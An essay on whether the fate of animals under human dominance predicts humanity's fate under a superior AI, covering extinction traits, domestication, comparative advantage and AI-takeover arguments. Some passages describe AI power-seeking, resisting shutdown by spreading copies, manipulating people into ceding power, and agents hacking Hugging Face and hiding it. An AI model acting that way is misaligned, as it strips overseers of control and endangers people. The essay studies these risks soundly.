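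The risk from slow breeding shows up more clearly in the time between generations than in litter size. In *Ecological traits predict extinction risk of the world's traded carnivores*, Torres-Romero, Allen and colleagues (2026) studied 129 carnivores covered by the main treaty on wildlife trade. In their model, a species with average traits had about an even chance of being threatened. A generation time one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds by 2.56, raising the chance to about 72%. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of 1.32 to 4.95. Using a wider variety of habitats multiplied the odds by 0.40, lowering the chance to about 29%.

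Island species show the danger of having nowhere else to live. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34% of land vertebrates living only on islands are threatened and 3.1% have died out since 1500. For other land vertebrates, the figures are 19% and 0.3%. Among the island species, larger body size was associated with higher risk in mammals (an effect of 0.43 per standard deviation), reptiles (0.27) and birds (0.24), but not in amphibians.

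Large animals are at risk partly because hunters prefer them. Hunting for meat and other products threatens close to 60% of land mammals that weigh over a tonne, according to *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals*. Large carnivores, which people fear, also do badly. *Glimmers of hope in large carnivore recoveries* reports that 38% of these species are threatened, compared with 18% of all vertebrates. This is weak evidence that fear is the cause, since their size, slow breeding and need for a lot of space could also explain it.

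The traits that put a species at risk vary with what people are doing. Among primates, hunting mainly endangers large species, logging endangers those that cannot easily change their habits, and farming endangers those that live in trees, according to *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future*.

They also vary with the period. *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 210 species had survived in 64 forests. Over the past 130,000 years, large mammals with long generations were more likely to die out. But among species that still lived in a region, large, slow-breeding ones were more likely to persist at a particular site. The researchers suggest this is because most of their cameras were in protected areas, where people look after such animals. In line with that explanation,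 *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found that birds and mammals with longer generations were more likely to have growing populations.

Another possible reason is that the most vulnerable large animals are already gone. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* found that heavier mammals there were at lower risk after adjusting for range, brain size and generation time. A small range therefore predicts risk more consistently than a large body does.

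### Which animals could people domesticate?

The geographer Jared Diamond proposed that people could domesticate a large mammal only if it met all six of his conditions. It had to eat food that people could easily supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, not be prone to panic, and live in groups with a hierarchy that a human could take over. Diet rules out most large carnivores. By Diamond's rule of thumb, raising a 500 kg cow takes about 5,000 kg of fodder, while raising a carnivore of the same weight would take 5,000 kg of meat, which would require about 50,000 kg of fodder to produce.

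The archaeologist Melinda Zeder distinguished three pathways to domestication:

- Commensal: animals came to settlements for food, grew used to people and later formed a partnership with them. Dogs, cats and chickens followed this route.
- Prey: hunters began to manage herds that were becoming scarce, and later controlled their breeding. This is how sheep, goats and cattle became farm animals.
- Directed: people who already kept animals captured another species for a particular purpose, as they did with horses, donkeys and, much later, mink.

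A species can have more than one fate. Brown rats are now pests, research animals and pets. Laboratory and pet rats descend from brown rats that had already adapted to living around people, according to *The origins of the domesticate brown rat (Rattus norvegicus)*.

*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four proposed traits predicted domestication across 65 hoofed species. Body weight, variety of diet and living in groups did not. The only one that did was capture myopathy, a form of muscle damage that can kill an animal after a chase or rough handling. Zebras are prone to it, unlike horses. Steklis and colleagues suggest that zebras kept an extreme response to danger because they continued to live among many large predators.

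The four traits together explained only 21% of the variation, and the scoring makes the result hard to interpret. Wild species scored 0, species domesticated by the commensal or prey pathway scored 1, and those domesticated by the directed pathway scored 2, which treats the directed species as the easiest to domesticate. Zeder thought that these species often lacked the helpful traits and that experienced keepers had worked around this. Domestication may also have bred capture myopathy out of some animals. The study is therefore better evidence against simple lists of traits than for capture myopathy as the explanation.

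If Zeder is right, whether an animal can be domesticated depends partly on the skill of the keeper. Early farmers could not have kept mink in large numbers, but twentieth-century fur companies could.

### Which animals can live in cities?

Santini, González‐Suárez and colleagues (2018), in *One strategy does not fit all*, identified 190 mammal species that regularly live in or visit towns, about 3.4% of the total, and compared them with species from the same regions that don't do either. Larger litters were associated with city life in most groups. In the best models for species that live in towns full time, the effect of litter size per standard deviation was 0.70 for bats, 0.52 for carnivores and 0.21 for primates. For insectivores such as shrews and hedgehogs, the best model included no direct effect of any trait, though the sample was small.

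Birds follow a different pattern. Fanelli, Bonier and Martin (2026), in *Ecological and life history traits predict urban tolerance in North American birds*, scored 431 species by how common they are in built-up and brightly lit areas. The number of eggs a species lays in a year made no difference. Smaller species tolerated cities better (an effect of −0.12 per standard deviation of body size), and so did longer-lived ones (0.09). Habitat made a larger difference, with birds that breed in several kinds of habitat averaging 1.67 for tolerance and birds of the northern conifer forests averaging 1.01.

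Intelligence does not reliably help animals live alongside people. Santini and colleagues found that city-living species had larger brains in some groups of mammals. But relative brain size did not predict which birds lived in seven European cities, according to *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*. In both the mammal and bird studies, as in the studies of extinction, flexible animals that can use many foods or habitats tend to cope better with people.

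### Where people fall on these traits

The same traits can be used to describe people, who come out as an odd mixture.

| Trait | People | What it suggests, judging by other species |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | About 50 kg on average, counting children | Higher risk of extinction |
| Breeding | Usually one child at a time, with over 25 years between generations | Higher risk of extinction, and poor value as livestock |
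| Range | Nearly all land outside Antarctica | Very low risk of extinction |
| Diet and habitat | Extremely varied | Lower risk, and a good chance of living on leftovers |
| Social life | Groups, often with leaders | Easier to keep in captivity |
| Danger to others | Armed and able to organise | More likely to be persecuted, and harder to keep |

People are heavy and breed slowly, like gorillas and elephants, but they also have a wide range and a varied diet, like rats. They weigh about six times the threshold above which mammals face more risk, but their range is more than fifteen times the size above which mammals are usually safe.

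In the study by Pavoine and colleagues, geographic range had a somewhat stronger effect than body weight, which would favour people, who are widely distributed. But people fall far outside the study's data, and their wide distribution partly results from their own dominance. A stronger competitor could take land from them, as they took it from lions and wolves. Large numbers would not guarantee safety either, since there were still billions of passenger pigeons less than a century before the species went extinct.

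People also have only some of the traits that make a species easy to domesticate. They eat almost anything and accept leaders, but their children take well over a decade to grow up, and adults plan escapes and revolts. Even so, slave owners held families in bondage for generations, though they needed laws, patrols and constant violence to do it.

### How the answer changes with what is counted

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If most species had flourished under human dominance, that would be some reason to expect people to flourish under a superior AI. But the share that has flourished depends on what unit we count.

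Roughly 28 of 5,500 mammal species, or 0.5%, are flourishing in the sense that people have made them far more numerous than they would otherwise be. These are about 25 domesticated species, the house mouse, the brown rat and the black rat. Nearly three times as many mammal species (74) have fewer than 1,000 individuals left, according to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*.

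The number of wild land mammals can be estimated from bats, which weigh about 2 Mt in total and make up two-thirds of wild land mammals by number. If the average bat weighs 25 grams, there are about 80 billion bats and 120 billion wild land mammals. Domesticated mammals number about 7 billion, and rats and mice in towns perhaps 2 billion. These flourishing species then account for 9 billion out of about 130 billion individuals, or 7%. If the wild total is wrong by a factor of three, the share could be as low as 2% or as high as 18%.

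By weight, domesticated mammals come to about 650 Mt and wild ones to about 60 Mt, so the flourishing share is 92%.

A fourth count includes only the closest living relatives of humans. Pavoine and colleagues listed six great ape species besides humans, all threatened. Their list leaves out a seventh, the critically endangered Tapanuli orangutan, which biologists described as a separate species in 2017.

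| Unit (people left out) | Flourishing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | 28 | 5,500 | 0.5% |
| Individual mammals | 9 billion | 130 billion | 7% |
| Weight of mammals | 650 Mt | 710 Mt | 92% |
| Great ape species | 0 | 7 | 0% |

Under a looser standard, where a species only has to avoid being threatened with extinction, about three-quarters of mammal species pass, but still none of the great apes do. A standard based on welfare would exclude many of the pigs and cattle that make up most of the total by weight.

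Species counts are useful for judging whether humanity will survive, while counts of individuals, along with their welfare, are useful for judging how individual people will live. Total weight shows which species get the food and land, but no person's prospects depend on the total weight of humanity.

The counts of individuals and weight also cover only the animals alive today, which include a billion pigs because people chose to breed them. People alive when a superior AI appeared would be in the position of the animals alive before human dominance began. A mammal picked at random from that time would probably have been a wild bat or rodent, and would have been very unlikely to be an ancestor of modern cattle.

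The great apes, which seem the closest match to people in body, mind and pace of breeding, are a warning about what can happen to intelligent animals that lose control of their land. They can't tell us how likely people are to meet the same fate, because there are only seven species, all living in the tropical forests of Africa and South-East Asia, where they face similar threats. Pavoine and colleagues also found no sign that being closely related to humans in itself raises a mammal's risk. Apes are in trouble for the same reasons as other large, slow-breeding forest animals with small ranges.

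### One dominant species

Even if everyone agreed on the unit, 5,500 species would provide much less evidence for a base rate than 5,500 independent cases. The fates of cattle, wolves and gorillas all depended on the needs and tastes of one dominant species, so one change in that species would have altered thousands of fates at once. If people had evolved as strict plant-eaters, for example, they would probably have bred far fewer cattle, pigs and sheep, and wild grazing animals might have kept much more of their land.

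Statisticians have the same difficulty when they survey many pupils from a single school. They usually correct for it by dividing the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between cases that share a cause. With a correlation of only 0.1, 5,500 species provide about as much information as ten independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, as much as two. Nobody can measure the true correlation, because that would require several dominant species to compare.

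Biologists already make a similar correction for ancestry. Pavoine et al. and Steklis et al. both accounted for the tendency of related species, such as horses and donkeys, to share traits. They could not correct for every species in their data having lived under the same dominant species.

Human societies provide some variety. Alberta kept rats out while New York did not, and the treatment of wolves differs between countries. But all these societies need farmland, most of them eat meat, and they copy one another's methods. Other animals don't provide a second case, because no other species has controlled the fate of most large animals. Some species do domesticate others, but according to *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*, the prey and directed pathways to domestication require deliberate behaviour that researchers have seen only in humans.

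Some of the conditions probably apply more widely than others. A population that breeds slowly will recover slowly from any cause of death, and a single disaster can wipe out a species confined to one small area. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* reviews evidence that small ranges and large bodies were also associated with extinction before humans existed, so these weaknesses do not depend on who or what is dominant. Other conditions, such as the value of meat, the need for labour and the appeal of a gorilla's face, vary with the dominant party, and they explain much of the difference between the animals that people bred, ignored and protected.

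## Does the comparison carry over from animals to people?

The fate of many animals depends on particular human tastes, such as a taste for beef or a fondness for gorillas, which a superior AI might not share. Writers on AI who compare people with animals mostly argue more generally that those with much less power end up depending on those with more.

### How writers on AI use the comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a wide audience in 2014. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2014), he argued that the fate of many species now depends more on people than on the animals themselves, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine much cleverer than people. He added that people have the advantage of making the first move. Envisioning, a glossary of technology, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularising the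 idea as the gorilla problem. Gorillas are clever and sociable but have almost no influence over what people do to them.

Ngo (2020) calls this comparison the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. People control the world through complex societies and advanced technology, and AI systems may become better than people at the tasks that keep people in control. If those systems did not want to obey, humanity would be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

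Carlsmith (2021) gives a more guarded version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argues that if chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful, and that people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". In a 2024 essay, he wrote that he often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

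Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison in a 2026 news interview reported in Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*. He described AI systems that gain power, use up resources and make the world unliveable for people without bearing them any ill will. One interviewer remarked that she poisons the ants in her kitchen although she doesn't hate them. Soares draws a much stronger conclusion than Carlsmith, writing in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

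The shared argument has three premises:

1. People gained control over other animals because they were more intelligent.
2. AI systems may come to exceed people in the same way.
3. Once one party has that much more power, the other's fate depends on what the stronger party is trying to do.

These premises support only the conclusion that people would depend on the AI. Soares's forecast also requires that the AI's goals will conflict with human ones, which Ngo lists as a separate premise. Ngo is most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that it will pursue long-term, large-scale goals.

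### Did intelligence give people their power?

Soares told the podcast host Jim Rutt that by intelligence he means whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates bookish people from athletic ones. Intelligence in this sense doesn't seem to be enough for control, because cleverer animals don't usually rule less clever ones. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them. Its author knew of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area runs the local ecosystem, and suspected that humans differ from other animals in kind.

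The most likely difference is culture, meaning the tools, techniques and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. A single person without education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well, and of small, isolated societies that lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats.

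Economic history supports the same conclusion. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took about 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years in the industrial era. The figures for prehistory are very rough. But human brains changed little between the first farms and the first factories, so accumulated knowledge and larger populations must explain most of the acceleration.

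However, people seem to have needed only simple technology and a modest amount of shared knowledge to overpower other animals. Hunters with spears and fire were killing large animals tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and most of the largest plant-eaters died out.

The first premise therefore needs rewording. People gained control because they could learn from one another and build up knowledge faster than other animals could adapt. Intelligence made this possible, as Bostrom also argues, but an intelligent animal that could not pass on what it learned would have stayed roughly as powerful as a chimpanzee.

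### Could AI systems overtake people in the same way?

If human power comes from culture, people may already have crossed the threshold that matters. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't. On this view, AI could accumulate knowledge faster than people do, but the gap between AI and people could never be like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

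AI systems start with a large share of human culture, because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They can also pass on what they learn much more easily than people can. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a trained AI system can take minutes, and the copy knows everything the original does. Carlsmith notes that computer chips cycle about ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This shows how far biology is from the physical limits, though it doesn't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster, since each cycle does very little.

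Speed alone could open a dangerous gap. Suppose AI systems add to knowledge ten times as fast as people would without them. After ten years, they would have made a century of progress, and people who relied on their own discoveries would be 90 years behind. That gap is tiny compared with the one between people and chimpanzees, but an army with the weapons of 1936 would stand little chance against a modern one. In the late nineteenth century, European states conquered most of Africa with the help of better guns, ships and medicines, although Africans were just as intelligent as Europeans.

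People could narrow the gap by using what the AI systems discovered, if they had access to it and could understand it. The gap could also be narrower where knowledge takes time to gather however fast anyone thinks, as in a ten-year medical trial.

AI systems can already act in large groups. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that many tried to hide what they had done. Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports Russell's stronger claim that AI has crossed a threshold researchers long feared, where a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever they are. The Hugging Face incident does not establish that much, since people found out about it and, as far as anyone knows, it did no lasting harm. But it does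 make the second premise harder to dismiss as speculation about a distant future.

### Does an AI need a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves compete for rank because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, he said, whereas orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and have no such drive. The cleverest people seldom run countries or companies, and many leaders employ advisers more intelligent than themselves. LeCun expects people to design AI systems that resemble these advisers, so people would still set the agenda.

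The usual reply is that an AI could seek control as a means to other goals. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that an agent that plans ahead has reason to gain and keep power, because power helps it achieve almost anything else. An AI system with a long task to finish would do better if nobody could switch it off and it had more money and computers.

The animal record supports part of this reply. A farmer who drains a marsh has no urge to dominate frogs, but the frogs still lose their home. Most declines in wild species are side effects like this.

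LeCun could answer that the farmer has ambitions of his own, whereas an AI adviser doesn't need any. The dispute is then about whether developers can reliably build highly capable systems that either have no far-reaching goals or give way when people object. Ngo agrees that motives matter, because humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. He also concedes that his arguments about AI goals may assume that AIs are more like people than they really are.

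Human advisers are an imperfect comparison for AI because they can lose their jobs or go to prison, cannot copy themselves, and usually share much of their employer's outlook. Even so, some trusted subordinates have become dictators. The agents that hacked Hugging Face are also evidence that today's training does not always produce obedient AI. LeCun is right that greater intelligence need not bring a desire for control, but his objection holds only if people can build the kind of AI he describes.

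### What can people do that animals could not?

People can speak, bargain, make laws, own property and foresee a change in who holds power, none of which gorillas could do when humans took control of their forests. Each of these abilities would help people while the gap in power between them and AI was small, but some would lose their value sooner than others as the gap grew.

Speech would remain useful longest for telling an AI system what people want and why. Keepers, as Schmidt points out, have to guess what a pig wants. But an AI could know what people want and still not act on it. Speech also gives the stronger party a kind of influence that farmers don't have over cows, since a superior AI might persuade people to give up power willingly.

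Fluent speech can also make an AI system seem more like a person than it is. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and spoke of his love for them. In 2003, a bear killed him and his girlfriend. AI systems may be easier to misjudge than bears because developers train them to seem human.

To bargain, people need something to offer or a threat to make. Whether they would have anything to offer depends on what an AI needs. Threats work because fighting is dangerous, as the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 with the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over food worth 2 points. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. If the loser of a fight loses 10 points and each hawk wins half its fights against other hawks, hawks average −4 points when they meet each other.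 A population of only hawks therefore does badly, and the stable mix is one hawk to every four doves.

One reader of the LessWrong post used this game to argue that the cleverer side need not win. The game is also known as Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve will beat a cleverer opponent who can. People could try something similar by committing to shut down AI systems that exceed a certain limit.

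Such threats don't deter a side that can't be badly hurt. Suppose one animal wins every fight and loses only 0.1 points by fighting. It gets 1.9 points if it attacks and 1 if it shares, so it does better by always attacking. People have leverage while they can switch off the computers that AI systems run on, but they would have much less once the systems had copies that nobody could reach.

Degroot (2026) proposes in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* that AI should serve human needs and that humanity should also adapt to AI's needs. People could get better terms early on. Unlike domesticated animals, they could understand the agreement, but Palmer's point about consent would still apply if they could no longer refuse.

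Law and property let people hold others to a bargain long after they have made it, but only if someone can enforce the terms. The United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native American nations, whose leaders could argue their case in detail, and then took much of the land it had promised to leave them. The treaties protected the nations only when the United States' own institutions chose to honour the terms. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break such treaties without the nations' consent. Some of the promises later regained force, as in 2020, when the Court held that a reservation promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s still existed for the purposes of criminal law.

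AI systems might also want property rules for dealing with one another, and might find it simplest to respect what people own as well. But they could also exclude people from those rules. Slave-owning societies had detailed property laws that treated some people as property.

Foresight is probably the most valuable of these abilities, because people can use it before the gap opens. Gioino reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, but does not think this is inevitable. Soares wants countries to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a danger as nuclear weapons, and said that with an unlimited budget he would buy up the supply chain for AI chips. Ngo uses an analogy from Russell to explain why uncertainty is no reason to wait. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare even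 if they doubted the message or did not know whether the aliens were hostile.

But people who see a disaster coming do not always stop causing it. Whaling countries kept hunting for decades as whales became scarcer, partly because each expected the others to kill any whales it spared. An AI company that fears its own products has a similar reason to keep developing them if it expects its rivals to build similar ones anyway.

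People also build AI systems and train them on human writing, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tests how much such influence would help by imagining that ants had shaped humans to serve them. In one of his fictional memoirs, a human cares far more about killing an anteater than about his own safety. Conitzer finds no way of shaping humans that would have satisfied the ants completely.

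### Do most species get along?

On a more hopeful reading of the animal record, catastrophic conflict between species is the exception. Some species benefit each other, which biologists call mutualism. For example, honeybees pollinate crops, and beekeepers house and protect the bees. People avoid other species, such as jellyfish, because swimming elsewhere is easier than wiping them out. People are indifferent to most of the rest, including nearly all plankton. Other animals also coexist peacefully with each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them, and the wolves hunt rodents and leave the young monkeys alone.

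People who favour this reading argue that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with others or avoid them, as well as to kill them, so it is not in itself a reason to expect a worse outcome. Kornetzke (2026) argues similarly in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that even an AI that saw people as a threat could negotiate with them, deter them or leave Earth for the much larger resources of the solar system. Kornetzke is right that extermination does not follow automatically from superior intelligence. But the essay also lists manipulating people and becoming impossible to control among the alternatives, and either of these would leave people dependent on the AI without killing anyone.

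The hopeful reading also depends on which species people count. Counting every species makes catastrophe look rare, because sea species that people barely encounter far outnumber large land animals. But people live on land and use a lot of energy, water and minerals, which an AI might also want, so large animals that need the same land as people are a closer comparison than plankton.

Animals have often fared worse as people became more capable. The passenger pigeon survived alongside hunters until the hunters had the telegraph and the railway, and people in North America put up with the screwworm until scientists learned to sterilise it. Both relationships looked stable, but they lasted only until people had the means to end them.

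Indifference is the least reassuring of the three relationships, since farmers and loggers destroy most habitat without any interest in the animals there. Mutualism is safer for a species' numbers, but it can be bad for individuals. Some people who make this argument count domestication as mutualism and point to well-fed pet cats. Broiler chickens would also count, and they are numerous because people find them useful, but often live badly for the same reason.

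### What does dependence leave open?

Dependence does not determine how well the weaker party lives. Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas both depend on people, but mountain gorillas are increasing while Grauer's gorillas have declined steeply. People guarded the mountain gorillas far more closely. The gap in intelligence between people and gorillas is the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from it.

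People who accept the comparison also disagree widely about what will happen. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that AI would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity by 2070, and the next year he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Soares thinks humanity is more likely than not to die out within the next ten years. Their forecasts depend on how likely an AI's goals are to conflict with human goals and whether people could correct the problem in time, and the history of other animals gives little evidence about either.

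## Would a superior AI have a use for people?

A farmer feeds cattle because they produce milk and meat, whether or not he cares about them. If people could supply something that a superior AI wanted, with fewer resources than machines would need, the AI would have a similar reason to keep them alive. They would resemble farmed animals if the AI bred them for a product, and working animals if it kept them for their labour.

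### What could an AI farm people for?

People eat animals because animal bodies turn grass and grain into food that human bodies can use. A machine that runs on electricity doesn't need food. Human bodies would also be a poor source of power, since a person gives off no more energy than their food contained. An AI could get more energy by burning the crops directly, and far more by covering the fields with solar panels.

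Data are a more plausible product. Developers trained today's AI systems largely on human writing, and they still pay people to write examples and rate answers. But an AI can keep a recording of human behaviour and reuse it indefinitely, whereas a farm has to keep producing milk. AI systems can also generate their own training material in fields where they can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. New data about people would stay useful as long as the AI needed to predict or please them, but it would only need to do that if it had some other reason to deal with people.

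An AI might want research subjects for longer. Biologists keep mice partly because nobody can simulate a whole mouse, and an AI might keep people to learn how evolved minds work. It would probably need thousands of people for this rather than billions, and only until it could simulate them accurately with fewer resources. The chimpanzees that spent decades in laboratory cages show how bad such a life could be.

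Approval could be the hardest product to replace. Developers reward AI systems for answers that people rate highly, and a system might come to want high ratings for their own sake. If any signal of approval would do, the system could produce it itself. If it wanted approval from real people, no machine could replace them, but the AI would have reason to breed people who were easy to please, as breeders selected broiler chickens for fast growth. Nobody knows how likely an AI is to develop such a goal. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that any product would keep people in demand. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

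Even the farming of animals may not last. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal advocates, argues that factory farming would not survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, because so much else would change.

An AI is therefore unlikely to farm people, but in terms of welfare, farming could be worse than extinction. If people died out, total human welfare from then on would be zero. If an AI kept 10 billion people with an average welfare of −1, the total would be −10 billion in each generation. Both extinction and a permanent farm would prevent all the good lives that people might otherwise have had.

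### Why weaker workers can still gain from trade

An AI that did every job better than people could still gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo explained the reason, now called comparative advantage, in 1817. If an AI and a person can both design parts and repair machines, the AI could gain by doing the task where its advantage is larger and trading with the person for the other.

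| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Working alone for eight hours, the person could make 4 designs and 4 repairs. Suppose the person instead makes 8 repairs and trades 4 of them to the AI for 10 designs each. The person ends the day with 4 repairs and 40 designs, and the AI gives up 40 designs instead of the 100 it would have forgone by making the 4 repairs itself. Both sides gain at any exchange rate between 1 and 25 designs per repair.

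### When wages no longer pay for food

This example counts only hours of work. It assumes the person stays alive, and it leaves out the land that grows their food.

The AI would pay at most 25 designs for a repair, so the person's 8 repairs a day could earn at most 200 designs, which the AI makes in two hours. Suppose the land that feeds the person could instead power the AI's machines for three extra hours a day. The land is then worth 300 designs a day to the AI, and the person cannot afford that rent on a wage of 200. If better robots let the AI do 50 repairs an hour, it would give up only 2 designs to do each one, and the person's daily wage would fall to 16 designs at most.

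Comparative advantage still holds in both cases. The person gives up fewer designs per repair than the AI does and can still find work, but it doesn't pay enough to live on. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same point about horses, whose work was not always worth the hay they needed.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how this could happen to a whole economy. The argument uses a standard formula for total output:

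*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI systems can replace people in every task, each new system adds to *L*. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by a thousand while land stays the same. The wage then halves, unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

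Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not for ever, because innovation has physical limits. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. With AI systems, wages could stay below that level, because the systems could go on working for less than a person needs to eat. Barnett guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

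*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, like the two machine-hours in the example. Labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, but workers as a group still earn more than they did before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as before. If they earned less than that in the economy with AI, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that is already efficient.

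Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects land and energy to become the limit eventually. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that people could keep physical jobs for a long time if moving and handling things takes far more computing power than reasoning does.

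Ricardo's argument also assumes that each side is free to refuse a trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had this freedom, and that a conqueror who can force people to work does not need to make them better off. An AI with that much power might still make people do whatever work they did best, but it could keep all of the gain.

### Are people like horses?

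In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance as horse labour had. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to superior AI in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*. People kept some horses because they were useful and others because they loved them, so an AI would likewise keep people only if they were useful to it or it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would not stay useful, because an advanced AI could turn the matter and energy they use into something that served it better. They add that horses would have declined even further if people had had cheaper, more lovable artificial ones.

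In a 2025 essay, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used horses to argue that steady progress can lead to sudden replacement. Jones wrote that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Numbers on farms fell more slowly, by about 70% between 1920 and 1950.

Jones's other example comes from Anthropic, where in 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after the company's AI model, Claude, began answering them, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. People asked many more questions because answers had become easier to get, much as more people rode horse-drawn omnibuses when fares fell. But the omnibus companies had to buy more horses to carry the extra passengers, whereas at Anthropic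 Claude answered the extra questions.

Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and revolt. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that these differences could protect people even if their labour lost most of its value. Voters could restrict some machines or share out the income from them. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, which came to $1,884 each in 2014. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They run a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

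People can live on capital only if they own some. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Governments could tax the owners of AI to support everyone else, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* warns that governments might help only their own citizens.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expect people to keep paying for human company and skill, for example from teachers, therapists and athletes. Restrepo is less sure, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment from an AI because the AI lacked a human touch. Even if people do prefer one another's services, a community whose members only serve each other still needs food and energy. If it doesn't own enough land to produce them, it has to sell something to those who do.

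Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that human labour will keep more of its value than horse labour did. On this account, engines were about equally superior to horses at every task, while AI may be a thousand times better than people at one job and only twice as good at another. People can then specialise in the work where they lag least. Unlike horses, they can also use new tools, such as tractors.

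The history of horses supports this argument less than Tabarrok suggests. Early tractors left some farm jobs to horses, and new equipment made horses more productive, but both advantages ended as engines improved. Uneven abilities and better tools can delay replacement for decades without preventing it. Tabarrok concedes that wages could fall even as people produced more, if the price of what they made fell faster than their output rose. Tabarrok also writes that the argument would weaken if robotics advanced greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated, because AI would then be a closer substitute for people.

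### Would a stronger AI tax people or rob them?

Property and votes protect people only while someone enforces their rights. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what an AI would do if people could no longer enforce them. The AI in this model cares nothing for human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson weakens their position in four stages:

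- Sanctions: People can punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity. The AI buys zinc as long as punishing it would cost people less than putting up with the theft.
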